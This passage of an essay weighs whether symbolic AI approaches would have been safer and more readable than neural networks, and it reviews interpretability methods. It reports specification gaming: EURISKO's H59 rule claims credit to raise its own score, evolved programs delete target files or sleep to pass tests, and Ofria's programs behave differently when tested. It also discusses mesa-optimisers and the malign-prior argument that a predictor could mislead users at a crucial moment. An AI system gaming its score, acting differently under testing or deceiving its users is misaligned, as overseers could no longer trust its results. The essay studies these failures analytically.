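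The second half holds only in small, stable worlds where designers can list the relevant harms. In the disk example, one unlisted action was enough to defeat a sensible constraint, and learning new concepts could leave a goal with nothing to refer to. These failures happen because the formula differs from what people meant. Making the formula easier to read may help someone notice them, but it doesn't remove them.

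A language model could close part of that gap. If a planner described its plan to erase the paper, a current model would very probably flag the problem, but only if the description mentioned that the contents would be lost. The system's working goal would also then consist partly of a neural network's judgements, which nobody can read as a formula.

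## Unintended goals in systems that search for programs

In the disk planner and the lawn network, a person wrote the goal. A system that searches for its own rules or programs is guided only by a score, so it can keep ones that score well but do something its designers never wanted. This happened with readable symbolic programs long before deep learning became dominant.

### A rule that took the credit

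Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and war games. It searched using heuristics, which are if-then rules of thumb. Each heuristic was a record with labelled slots for things such as its conditions, actions, creator and "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful it had been. Heuristics had the same format as other concepts, so EURISKO could apply heuristics to them and produce new ones.

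Lenat split the heuristics into so many slots that the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. He did this because changes to long pieces of code nearly always ruined them. Short, labelled pieces are also easier for a person to read.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Worth was supposed to measure usefulness, but Lenat couldn't see from reading H59 what was so good about it. He monitored it carefully and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist George Johnson reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that H59 did nothing else of any use. H59 could raise its own Worth because the score depended on records that heuristics could edit.

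Readable structure helped Lenat here. H59 was a separate rule with a name and a score, so he could watch it at work and find the exact action responsible. In a neural network, the same trick might have been spread over thousands of weights.

H59's high Worth score drew Lenat's attention, but he did not understand the rule when he first read it, even though he had designed the language it was written in. If H59 had claimed credit for only one discovery in ten, its Worth might have looked ordinary and he might never have examined it.

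Finding the trick didn't prevent others like it, either. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. This restricted what the heuristics could do, and it would have been just as useful if nobody could read them.

The same kind of search could also find loopholes that Lenat wanted. He used EURISKO to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of rules. Under one rule, each hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won in 1981 and 1982, even though the organisers changed the rules in between to remove the oddities it had exploited. Lenat was delighted because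 his goal was to win, but nothing in the search itself distinguished this loophole from H59's.

The story of H59 comes from Lenat himself. Others may be able to check it, since *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that people found the program in a Stanford archive after his death and that one of them has run it again.

### Evolved programs and their tests

Programs that evolve by mutation and selection have produced many similar surprises. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected accounts from the researchers involved. These are four of them:

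| Task | What the score rewarded | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty sorting program | A list with no numbers out of order | Returned an empty list |
| Produce a specified output | A small difference from the target files | Deleted the target files |
| Repair a program without runaway computation | Passing tests within a limit on processor use | Slept forever, which used no processor time |
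| Brake an aircraft landing on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero |

A programmer who read the first program would spot the problem at once. The perfect scores caused by the deleted files were harder to explain, because every other program received one too. Someone who read one of those other programs would have found broken code and nothing in it that explained the score.

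Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. He was studying small programs that copied themselves and could do so faster by performing certain tasks. He wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study something else. After every mutation, his system measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent.

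The speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the normal environment and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

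These programs were ordinary code, far too simple to understand that they were being tested. Selection against fast copying in the test was enough to produce programs that behaved differently there. A safety test for a more capable system could fail in the same way, whether or not the system is a neural network.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises happen. It does show that they can happen without a neural network.

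### When the learned program has its own aim

H59 performed one fixed action that happened to raise its score. It had no aim, although Johnson wrote that it had "learned how to cheat". A program that searches for ways to reach an aim is more worrying, because it can find new ways when its situation changes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training can produce a program that is itself an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser (also known as a learned optimiser).

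Suppose designers reward a program for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The program might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either aim would earn a perfect score. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture. Unlike in Lenat's case, the designers' score was fine, but the program learned a different aim from the one the score rewarded.

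Most of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues think favour learned optimisers apply to any search over expressive programs. One is variety. They model the choice between storing ready-made answers and learning to search with this formula, in which a larger total means better performance in each kind of situation:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total search effort available in training, N is the number of kinds of situation, x is how much searching the learned program does for itself, and f(x) is the effort needed to find a program that can do that much. Suppose P is 1,000 and finding a program with x = 10 takes 200 units. With two kinds of situation, a program of ready-made answers gets 1,000 / 2 = 500 units of search for each kind, while the searching program gets 800 / 2 + 10 = 410. With 100 kinds, the searching program gets more, 18 units against 10. The two are equal at 20 kinds.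 This toy model illustrates why a system for varied real-world tasks might benefit from learning to search.

A preference for short programs can also lead a learner to select a program that itself searches. A list of turns through one long maze may take more space than a program that solves any maze, so the learner could select the solver even if it has only seen one maze. Memory also makes such programs more likely, because they can store partial results and search for longer. Training a program to predict people may have the same effect, since people pursue aims and a program that can reason about those aims could use the same machinery to pursue its own. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favours answers worked out in advance.

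For gradient descent, the main condition is whether training can reach a learned optimiser at all. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the score, and a partial search routine may not improve it. Hubinger and colleagues apply this point to genetic algorithms, which also improve programs step by step. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty for complexity, which may push training towards compact solutions such as search.

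A learner that tries every program in order of size doesn't need useful halfway stages. Popper searches in roughly this way, though only over small sets of rules. In this respect, an exhaustive search over an expressive language would be more likely than gradient descent to find a learned optimiser, if it could reach programs of the necessary size. Hubinger and colleagues likewise think a learned optimiser is more plausible if the learner looks for the shortest program that solves a task. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth suspects that even the simplest algorithms that become intelligent will have this problem.

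These arguments are theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their best example is human evolution, which they offer only as an analogy. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people often choose not to have children. Still, the argument gives no reason to think that replacing neural networks with logical programs would remove the danger.

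### The malign prior

Paul Christiano has taken the worry about short programs to its extreme in an argument about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives every possible computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. To predict what comes next in a stream of data, one discards the programs that have already got something wrong and takes a weighted average of the predictions of the rest.

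No computer can carry this out in full, but it captures the idea that simple explanations are more likely to be right. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical case in which people use such a predictor to find out in advance what someone in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year, and then act on the answer.

Christiano's argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also sets out, has roughly six premises:

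1. *Some short programs contain whole universes.* Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules, takes very little code and produces complicated patterns.
2. *Some of these universes contain agents with goals.* If a universe is large and runs for long enough, something like life may appear in it.
3. *Some of these agents want to influence the prior.* They work out that their universe is a short program, and that people elsewhere may base important decisions on what such programs predict.
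4. *They know how to do it.* They identify ways in which a program might read data out of their universe, and arrange for the right data to appear there.
5. *Their programs get a large share of the votes.* An honest program that models our universe must also specify which camera in it produces the data, which takes many bits. The agents can save bits by concentrating on places where someone uses the prior for an important decision.
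6. *They change the prediction when it matters.* Until then their predictions are accurate, so nobody has a reason to discard their programs.

If all six hold, a mathematically perfect predictor could be excellent on average and still mislead its users at a crucial moment. The unintended goals would also be strange, because they would belong to beings inside the predictor's hypotheses.

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth and fifth premises. In the discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one critic argues that the agents could never learn how their program produces its output, because the instructions for output are separate from the laws of their universe. Nothing they observe would reveal which events count as output, so they could only guess, and greater intelligence would not improve the guess.

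Christiano replies that they don't need to know. They could send the same message in many ways at once, for instance through the most energetic events in their universe or through giant patterns of matter. He thinks a simple output rule is more likely to pick out one of these than a particular camera on Earth. He also argues that even if a civilisation has only a 1 percent chance of trying this, the penalty is about 7 bits, which is small. The critic answers that the plan needs many such unlikely choices, so it would depend on luck rather than sensible behaviour. The dispute depends on which programs are shorter, and nobody has calculated their lengths.

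Another objection is that the agents may lack the computing power to understand the prior well enough to influence it, since the prior includes their own universe and countless others. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses whether understanding the prior could take much less computation than using it. One commenter is reluctant to assume such a gap, while another replies that such gaps are very common because a problem usually has both slow and fast solutions.

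The argument has little direct bearing on practical Bayesian program learning, in which a learner gives each program a prior probability, usually higher for shorter programs, and updates it on examples. If such a learner considers programs of up to 30 instructions and stops each one after a second, a program that had to simulate a universe until life evolved would be cut off before it produced an answer.

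A milder version of the problem carries over. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" fit the training mazes equally well, and the prior may give more weight to the wrong one. A Bayesian learner has an advantage if it keeps both programs, because they will recommend different actions when a door is blue, and the system can then stop and ask a person. But it gets no such warning if it keeps only its best program, or if the right program has too little weight for the disagreement to be noticed.

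### Languages too weak to search

Designers could instead choose a language that can't express a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues note that a table with a separately learned answer for every input can never be an optimiser. The three-rule list for pneumonia patients can't be one either, since it only compares a few measurements with fixed limits. A small Bayesian network with a fixed graph is also safe if learning only fills in its probabilities, but a very large one could work like a computer circuit and compare plans.

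Datalog is a more interesting case. It is a logic language that can't create new objects, such as longer and longer lists, so every Datalog program is certain to finish. It can't run arbitrary programs, let alone simulate a universe. But it allows a rule to refer to itself, and that is enough for a simple search. Here is a Datalog program for the maze:

act(A) ← at(S), leads(S,A,T), good(T)

good(T) ← red(T)

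good(S) ← leads(S,A,T), good(T)

The first rule recommends any action A that leads from the current position S to a good position T. The others define a position as good if it contains something red or if some route leads from it to a position that does. The program is arguably a tiny learned optimiser, so the claim that Datalog rules out learned optimisers is too strong. But anyone can see that the program searches for "red" when the designers wanted "door", and can fix it by changing one word. That is an advantage over a neural network with the same goal, as long as the program stays short and the label "red" does correspond to things that are red.

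Weak languages don't prevent the simpler failures. Neither returning an empty list nor the asthma rule required any search, and H59 needed only permission to edit a record. Designers still have to check what the score rewards and keep the learner from changing the score.

The restriction also greatly limits what they can do. A table gives no answer for a maze that isn't in it. Datalog can't express an ordinary sorting program, because sorting means building a new list. Datalog can search a maze only if someone has listed every position and move, which takes at most 400 facts for a maze with 100 squares and four moves from each. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so nobody could list them all.

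As a compromise, people can write the search themselves and let the system learn only what the search needs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the pressure on the learned part to become an optimiser. The best chess and Go programs they describe already use a hand-written search through possible moves. People can inspect that search, but a neural network learns to judge the positions.

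## Whether these approaches could have become capable and stayed readable

The fifth premise was that the sidelined paradigms could have become as capable as neural networks while staying easier to read. Nobody has built such a system, but two very large hand-written systems, XCON and Cyc, give some idea of what happens as explicit systems grow. XCON checked computer orders in the 1980s, and Cyc, begun in 1984, is an attempt to write down common sense.

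### XCON

Customers ordered VAX computers from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) by choosing parts from a long list. Some orders lacked an essential part or included incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program, later called XCON, that corrected each order and worked out where every component should go in the cabinets.

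XCON was a commercial success. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. A teaching document from the University of Auckland gives DEC's own figure as about $40 million.

It also kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an insider's account, says the system arrived at DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules, had 1,000 about a year later and then reached 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to roughly 12 every working day.

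DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON still performed well in 1987, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

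One of XCON's rules, which the University of Auckland document translates into English, helps explain why. The rule seems to decide whether a particular disc drive can go in a cabinet, but its first condition is that the program has reached the step of mounting options in containers. That step determines which group of rules can apply. Someone who edits the rule therefore has to know the other rules in the group and the order of the steps. MYCIN's rules had the same weakness.

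Better design can reduce the problem. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe PROSE, a program that did a similar job for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's products. PROSE stored its product knowledge as descriptions. The language they were written in had no "not" or true "or", but it allowed PROSE to detect many contradictions automatically. With a little help, product experts could read these descriptions and correct them in meetings with the programmers.

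*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) is more encouraging still. It analysed years of logs from a company that sells "ripple-down rules" systems, in which an expert corrects a wrong answer by attaching an exception to the rule that produced it. Experts could add knowledge very quickly, however large or old the rule base was. But the logs don't show whether the experts could have predicted what the whole rule base would do, as a safety inspector would need to.

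So a rule base with thousands of rules can stay manageable. But XCON needed 6,200 rules just to configure one company's computers, and a general-purpose system would have to cover nearly everything else too.

### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc after EURISKO stopped making interesting discoveries. He concluded that programs like EURISKO lacked background knowledge, and decided to have people write that knowledge down. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough common sense to understand ordinary text. Around 1990, he thought this would happen by about 1995.

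Much of the knowledge was too obvious for anyone to have published. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cyc's staff found such facts. They took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head it is. The reader knows that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then made the fact as general as they could ("animals have heads"), added related ones (an animal has only one head and keeps it for life), and wrote everything in a logical language. These statements are true only by default, so an exception such as a two-headed calf doesn't break the system.

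Cyc combines such facts to answer questions. For example, it can infer that a mother watching her daughter take her first step is smiling, because daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is a significant achievement, people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and happy people smile. It can print the whole argument, along with the source of every fact. If a system like this recommended something terrible, its designers could find the premise responsible and change it. Lenat and Marcus also wanted an AI's current ethical principles to be explicit and open to inspection by everyone those principles affect.

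The summary of *CYC* reports that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written axioms by 1995. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 obituary for the project, puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Average output therefore rose only from about 10,000 axioms per person-year to 15,000. Entries took much less work after about 2015, but perhaps because many were customers' business rules, which are easier to write down than common sense. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total.

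A person who spent ten seconds on each of Cyc's rules would need about 42 working years to read them all. Even then, the reader couldn't be sure what Cyc would conclude, partly because small chances of error add up over a long argument. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only 37 percent of the time.

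Another reason is that general reasoning in Cyc's language is extremely slow, although the language can express almost anything people say. Cyc therefore also stores its knowledge in other forms, and has more than 1,100 specialised programs that reason with them. One uses chains of locations to answer questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another solves quadratic equations. Lenat's team meant the general theorem prover to be a last resort, but turned it off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

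This is a serious limitation for anyone checking a plan. The rules might imply that the plan is dangerous, but Cyc will report the danger only if one of its specialised programs derives it in time. An inspector who gets no warning can't tell whether the plan is safe or the search stopped too early.

Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work on finding suitable patients for doctors and on detecting insider trading. In one possible case, the program would learn from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and infer that they knew each other. But Cyc never reached the reading stage that Lenat had predicted. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc himself, but in *Remembering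 Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he calls it "a magnificent experiment" that at least showed the need to go beyond logic alone.

Cyc was one project with one director, so it can't show that every symbolic approach would have failed. But it is strong evidence that entering common sense by hand is too slow, and the alternative is for the system to learn it.

### The complexity of the world

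Yudkowsky and others have blamed part of the difficulty of alignment on deep learning's "giant inscrutable matrices", or huge tables of numbers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He asked whether facts such as "tires are usually black" would be written directly into the code of a more readable AI. If so, the code would become horribly complicated, because the world is complicated. If not, the code must define a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so is the one that trained GPT-3, and Yudkowsky still considers GPT-3's contents inscrutable.

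GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If a learning algorithm instead produced a Bayesian network with 175 billion arrows and unlabelled nodes, a person spending ten seconds on each arrow would need about 243,000 working years to read it. From each arrow, they would learn only that one unnamed variable influences another.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn similarly argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that a model that predicts all human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model that matches the best language models at this would be very hard to understand at first, whatever its form. The essay also argues that matrices are the most readable of the options known to work. Brains are harder to read because their cells fire at different times and researchers can't simply copy out the strength of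 every connection.

Nobody can test the main prediction yet, since no other kind of model predicts text as well as neural networks. The closest attempts are consistent with it. The largest probabilistic circuits, for example, have hundreds of thousands of unlabelled hidden states and still predict text less well.

Some of the world's complexity can be compressed, though, because a good theory can replace a huge list of facts, and it is often easier to read. For example, Cyc would have needed around a hundred million rules to state that mice aren't moose, moose aren't ants and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, its staff gave it the standard biological classification and one additional rule to assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

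Compression can also make things harder to read. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth points out that a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it further. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it also looks like noise. A designer could ask the learner to keep a longer and clearer version, as the people who rewrote the Riemann hypothesis proof did. But rewarding the learner only for accuracy and speed would not encourage it to keep that version.

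### What Legg's theorem proves

Wyeth also cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proved in 2006 that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must have roughly that complexity itself. The complexity of a sequence here is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it always predicts the next item correctly.

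For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program is just the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence it prints is only slightly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity.

This rules out a short program that can learn everything. It is much weaker evidence that a capable AI has to be unreadable. An AI can do well without coping with every possible sequence, because events in the world aren't arranged to contradict its predictions. The theorem is also about the program at the start, whereas the argument about tires is about what a learner has absorbed later. And "complex" here only means long, and something long can still be easy to read, like a telephone directory, which no short program could print.

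A model that stores a million unrelated yes-or-no facts needs at least a million bits, whether it stores them as rules, probabilities or weights. So a system that stores a great deal of knowledge has to be big, and whether people can find things in it depends on how it is organised.

### The case for known structure

Defenders of explicit methods can accept that a capable system would be huge. Some argue that designers don't need to understand every possible system, as long as they build theirs in a way that rules out certain problems. For example, it is easy to write a program that is certain to finish, but it can be practically impossible to tell whether an arbitrary program will. Someone made this point in 2025 using the Collatz conjecture, which had gone unproved for decades. It says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it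 and add one when it's odd, you will eventually reach 1. Programmers can avoid the problem by writing in Datalog, because every Datalog program finishes.

PROSE is a practical example. A computer could check it for contradictions partly because its language could not express certain things. However, "always finishes" and "contains no contradictions" are much easier to define than "does what its designers intend". Restricting a language also limits what it can do, as in Datalog.

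Another argument is that a learned system's contents could have a known format even if it held billions of items. Designers would know which part stores beliefs, which stores the goal and which searches for plans, and what counts as a concept in each. They might then not have to read most of the beliefs. A system that knows more than people do will have some beliefs they don't understand, but its goal could still be short and clear.

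This seems to me the best argument for the older methods, and it describes an advantage that ordinary language models lack. But the parts still depend on one another. Suppose a delivery robot has the readable goal of never hitting a person, and it comes to believe that the people on one street are holograms. It will drive through them even though its goal hasn't changed. The goal also has to refer to people in the robot's own terms, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

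Large readable models exist. Game engines simulate the physics of whole landscapes, film studios have programs that calculate how light reaches a camera, and epidemiologists simulate the spread of disease around the world. Perhaps no single person understands every line, but teams built these systems and can repair them. In each case, though, people already had a good theory of the subject, and they had no comparable theory of how to recognise a face or follow a conversation.

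Chess is somewhere in between. For decades, programmers wrote formulas for judging positions, such as this simplified one:

score = 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns + 0.1 × available moves

where each term is the program's count minus the opponent's. Programs with much longer formulas of this kind, combined with fast search, beat the best human players. Neural networks later judged positions better, and chess programs adopted them. Someone who thinks explicit AI would have been slow but workable can point out that the hand-written formulas were still improving when people lost interest in them.

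That point is fair for chess, where the program receives the exact position of every piece and the rules never change. It is weaker evidence about photographs or speech, where people can't list the relevant parts.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

It seems contradictory to think that neural networks can be understood but explicit alternatives are hopeless. If researchers can work out what a network does, they can presumably write it down as an explicit program, which raises the question of why they shouldn't write that program in the first place.

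One answer is that being able to translate a solution is different from being able to find it. Many networks use units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Any such network can be turned into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers. Here is a network with one input and two units:

y = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 2 − x)

To build the tree, ask of each unit whether its sum is positive. Once the answers are known, only simple arithmetic is left:

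- If x is 1 or less, y = 2 − x.
- If x is between 1 and 2, y = 1.
- If x is 2 or more, y = x − 1.

Each extra unit can double the number of end points. With enough inputs, a network of 300 units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ end points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The questions would also be hard to read, since each may concern a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs.

An ordinary tree-learning program would be unlikely to find such a tree, because it chooses one question at a time, based on how well each separates the examples. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of 20 switches are on. No single switch helps predict whether the light is on, so the program has no good first question, and the complete tree has more than a million end points.

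But a person could describe the same light with a one-line program that counts the switches. The example shows that decision trees are a bad way to find and express this rule, not that every readable method is. Critics of the decision-tree argument also point out that interpretability researchers are looking for the method the network uses, which may be compact, rather than for any program with the same outputs. They add that gradient descent found this method without any theory, so people with a good theory might find it with less computation.

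These approaches might have become capable and stayed readable, but nobody has a readable theory for vision or language. Until someone finds one, its existence is little help to people who have to build the system.

### Why the older methods lost

The best-known explanation is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while and then holds progress back, and that general methods that use more computation win in the long run. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

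Sutton's bitter lesson fits Cyc very well. It fits the other sidelined methods less well, because the two methods Sutton credits with winning are search and learning, and inductive logic programming uses both. The lesson therefore counts mainly against knowledge that people enter by hand, and there must be another reason why learned rules and learned Bayesian networks also fell behind.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues instead that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Deep learning mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, but the chips are also extremely good at this multiplication. They help logic programs much less, because a logic program has to follow many branches and look up scattered facts. On this view, another approach might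 have won if different chips had been available.

This is probably partly true, but symbolic AI also had favourable hardware for a time. In the 1980s, companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, and Cyc ran on them. Japan's government made AI the focus of its fifth-generation computing project, and Polit notes that American corporations were developing expert systems too. Despite this support, symbolic systems couldn't recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

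Lenat and Marcus think researchers saw how much work it would take to write tens of millions of rules and find a way to reason quickly with them, and looked for a "free lunch" in neural networks instead. They may be right about people's motives, but neural networks turned out to work well.

The kind of data also matters. Images and sounds reach a computer as long lists of numbers, and no single number is enough to identify them. A system has to weigh thousands of weak clues and give a probability as its answer. Any method that does this well will probably involve a lot of multiplying and adding, and so somewhat resemble a neural network. I think this explains more than the hardware does, and it suggests that better chips for logic would have helped symbolic systems reason but not recognize images or sounds.

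### Whether a slower path would have been safer

If explicit methods were slower but still workable, that might have been an advantage. Safety researchers would have had more time, and more of the early failures would have involved weak systems. A mistake by XCON, for example, might leave a customer's order missing a cable. People would also have had more control over what a hand-built system knew. Developers can leave facts about making poisons out of a system like Cyc, whereas a network trained on a large part of the internet learns many things that nobody chose to include.

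However, extra years only help if people use them well. Without powerful systems to study, researchers have to guess what those systems will be like, and can guess wrong. Much early theoretical work on AI safety assumed that an advanced AI would keep its decision procedure separate from its model of the world, which isn't true of language models. Readable systems might also have been easier to improve. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* called the ability to understand such systems a double-edged sword because it would strongly boost their capabilities.

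Hand-built systems might not have kept growing slowly, either. Lenat planned to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand only until it could read. If the plan had worked, then after a decade of careful checking, Cyc would have started learning faster than anyone could check what it learned.

It is also hard to see how everyone could have kept to explicit methods. Before 2012, few people had a strong reason to restrict neural networks, which were small and often less useful than their rivals. After that, companies and governments had strong incentives to use them. 1a3orn observes that when neural networks took off, simple systems that a student could build in their spare time overtook programs that had taken experts hundreds of thousands of hours. An agreement to avoid neural networks would have had to cover students as well as large laboratories.

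Waiting would have made it more tempting to break the agreement. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, someone who switched to neural networks after a 20-year delay could train a model with 256 times as much computation for the same money. Progress might then have come in a sudden jump, and researchers would have had less experience with weaker networks to learn from.

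Some people reply that if one method is likely to kill everyone and another isn't, the world should agree to use the second even if it works worse. That is reasonable if the danger is that great and the second method is safer, but the agreement would have to define what it forbids. A ban on learned tables of numbers would cover logistic regression, and a ban on large unlabelled models would cover the biggest probabilistic circuits. A limit on size or computation would be easier to write, but it would slow every kind of AI, so it wouldn't depend on choosing the older methods.

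## How well present neural networks can be inspected and steered

Neural networks are easier to inspect than they were in 1996, when Whitby called them inscrutable. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts inside a network, trace part of how it gets from a question to an answer, and change what it does through training or by adjusting its internal numbers. No sidelined system can do what a current language model does, so nobody can compare the two directly at equal capability. But how the sidelined systems work, and what happened as they grew, often give a fair idea of how easy they would have been to inspect and steer.

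### Finding concepts in the numbers

As a network processes a word, each of its units, called neurons, outputs a number called its activation. If every neuron stood for one concept, people could label the neurons like the nodes of a Bayesian network. But according to Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, a single neuron often seems to represent many unrelated concepts.

Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts. For example, "dog" could produce the activations (1, 0), "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, −0.87). The two numbers together show which concept is present, but the first neuron responds to all three and so has no sensible label. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because a car on a Tuesday would give (−1, 0), which matches none of them.

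A sparse autoencoder is a second network that undoes some of this packing. It rewrites the list of activations x as a sum of a few items from a very long menu:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction such as (−0.5, 0.87), and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the error in this copy of x, plus a penalty λ × (f₁ + … + fₙ) that pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers call the directions features, and name each one by reading the passages in which it is strongest. They test the name by turning the feature up or down and checking how the model's output changes. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. The features don't explain whatever the copy leaves out, which could include what an inspector is looking for.

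Naming a neural network's features is much like naming the predicates that ILP invents. At equal capability, ILP's predicates would probably be easier to name, because each has an exact definition. The hidden states of a large probabilistic circuit would be no easier to name than neurons, since they are just as unlabelled. Neuro-symbolic systems have been compared directly with an ordinary network on a small task, the computer-generated driving scenes, where their concepts were only slightly better than those extracted from the network.

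The packing problem may also be milder than researchers thought. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90 percent of its neurons had one main function, while only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that is correct, people could work with the neurons directly and might not need an autoencoder. Africa calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative.

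### Tracing an answer

A list of concepts doesn't show how a network uses them. In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, a method for following the steps behind one answer:

1. *Replace.* They train a more readable stand-in for the layers that process each word separately. It is made of sparse features like those above.
2. *Correct.* For one particular prompt, they add error terms for everything the stand-in gets wrong. They also copy the original network's attention, which determines how much information each word takes from each earlier word. The corrected stand-in now gives exactly the original answer.
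3. *Draw.* They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph.
4. *Prune and test.* They remove weak links and group similar features. Then they change some features in the original network and check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had identified the state as an intermediate step, much as Cyc would have.

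The accounts are far from complete. Without corrections, the best stand-in in the main study chose the same next word as the original network about half the time. When studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Nobody has measured how much of the model's behaviour as a whole can be explained this way, and neither figure is an estimate of it. Analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

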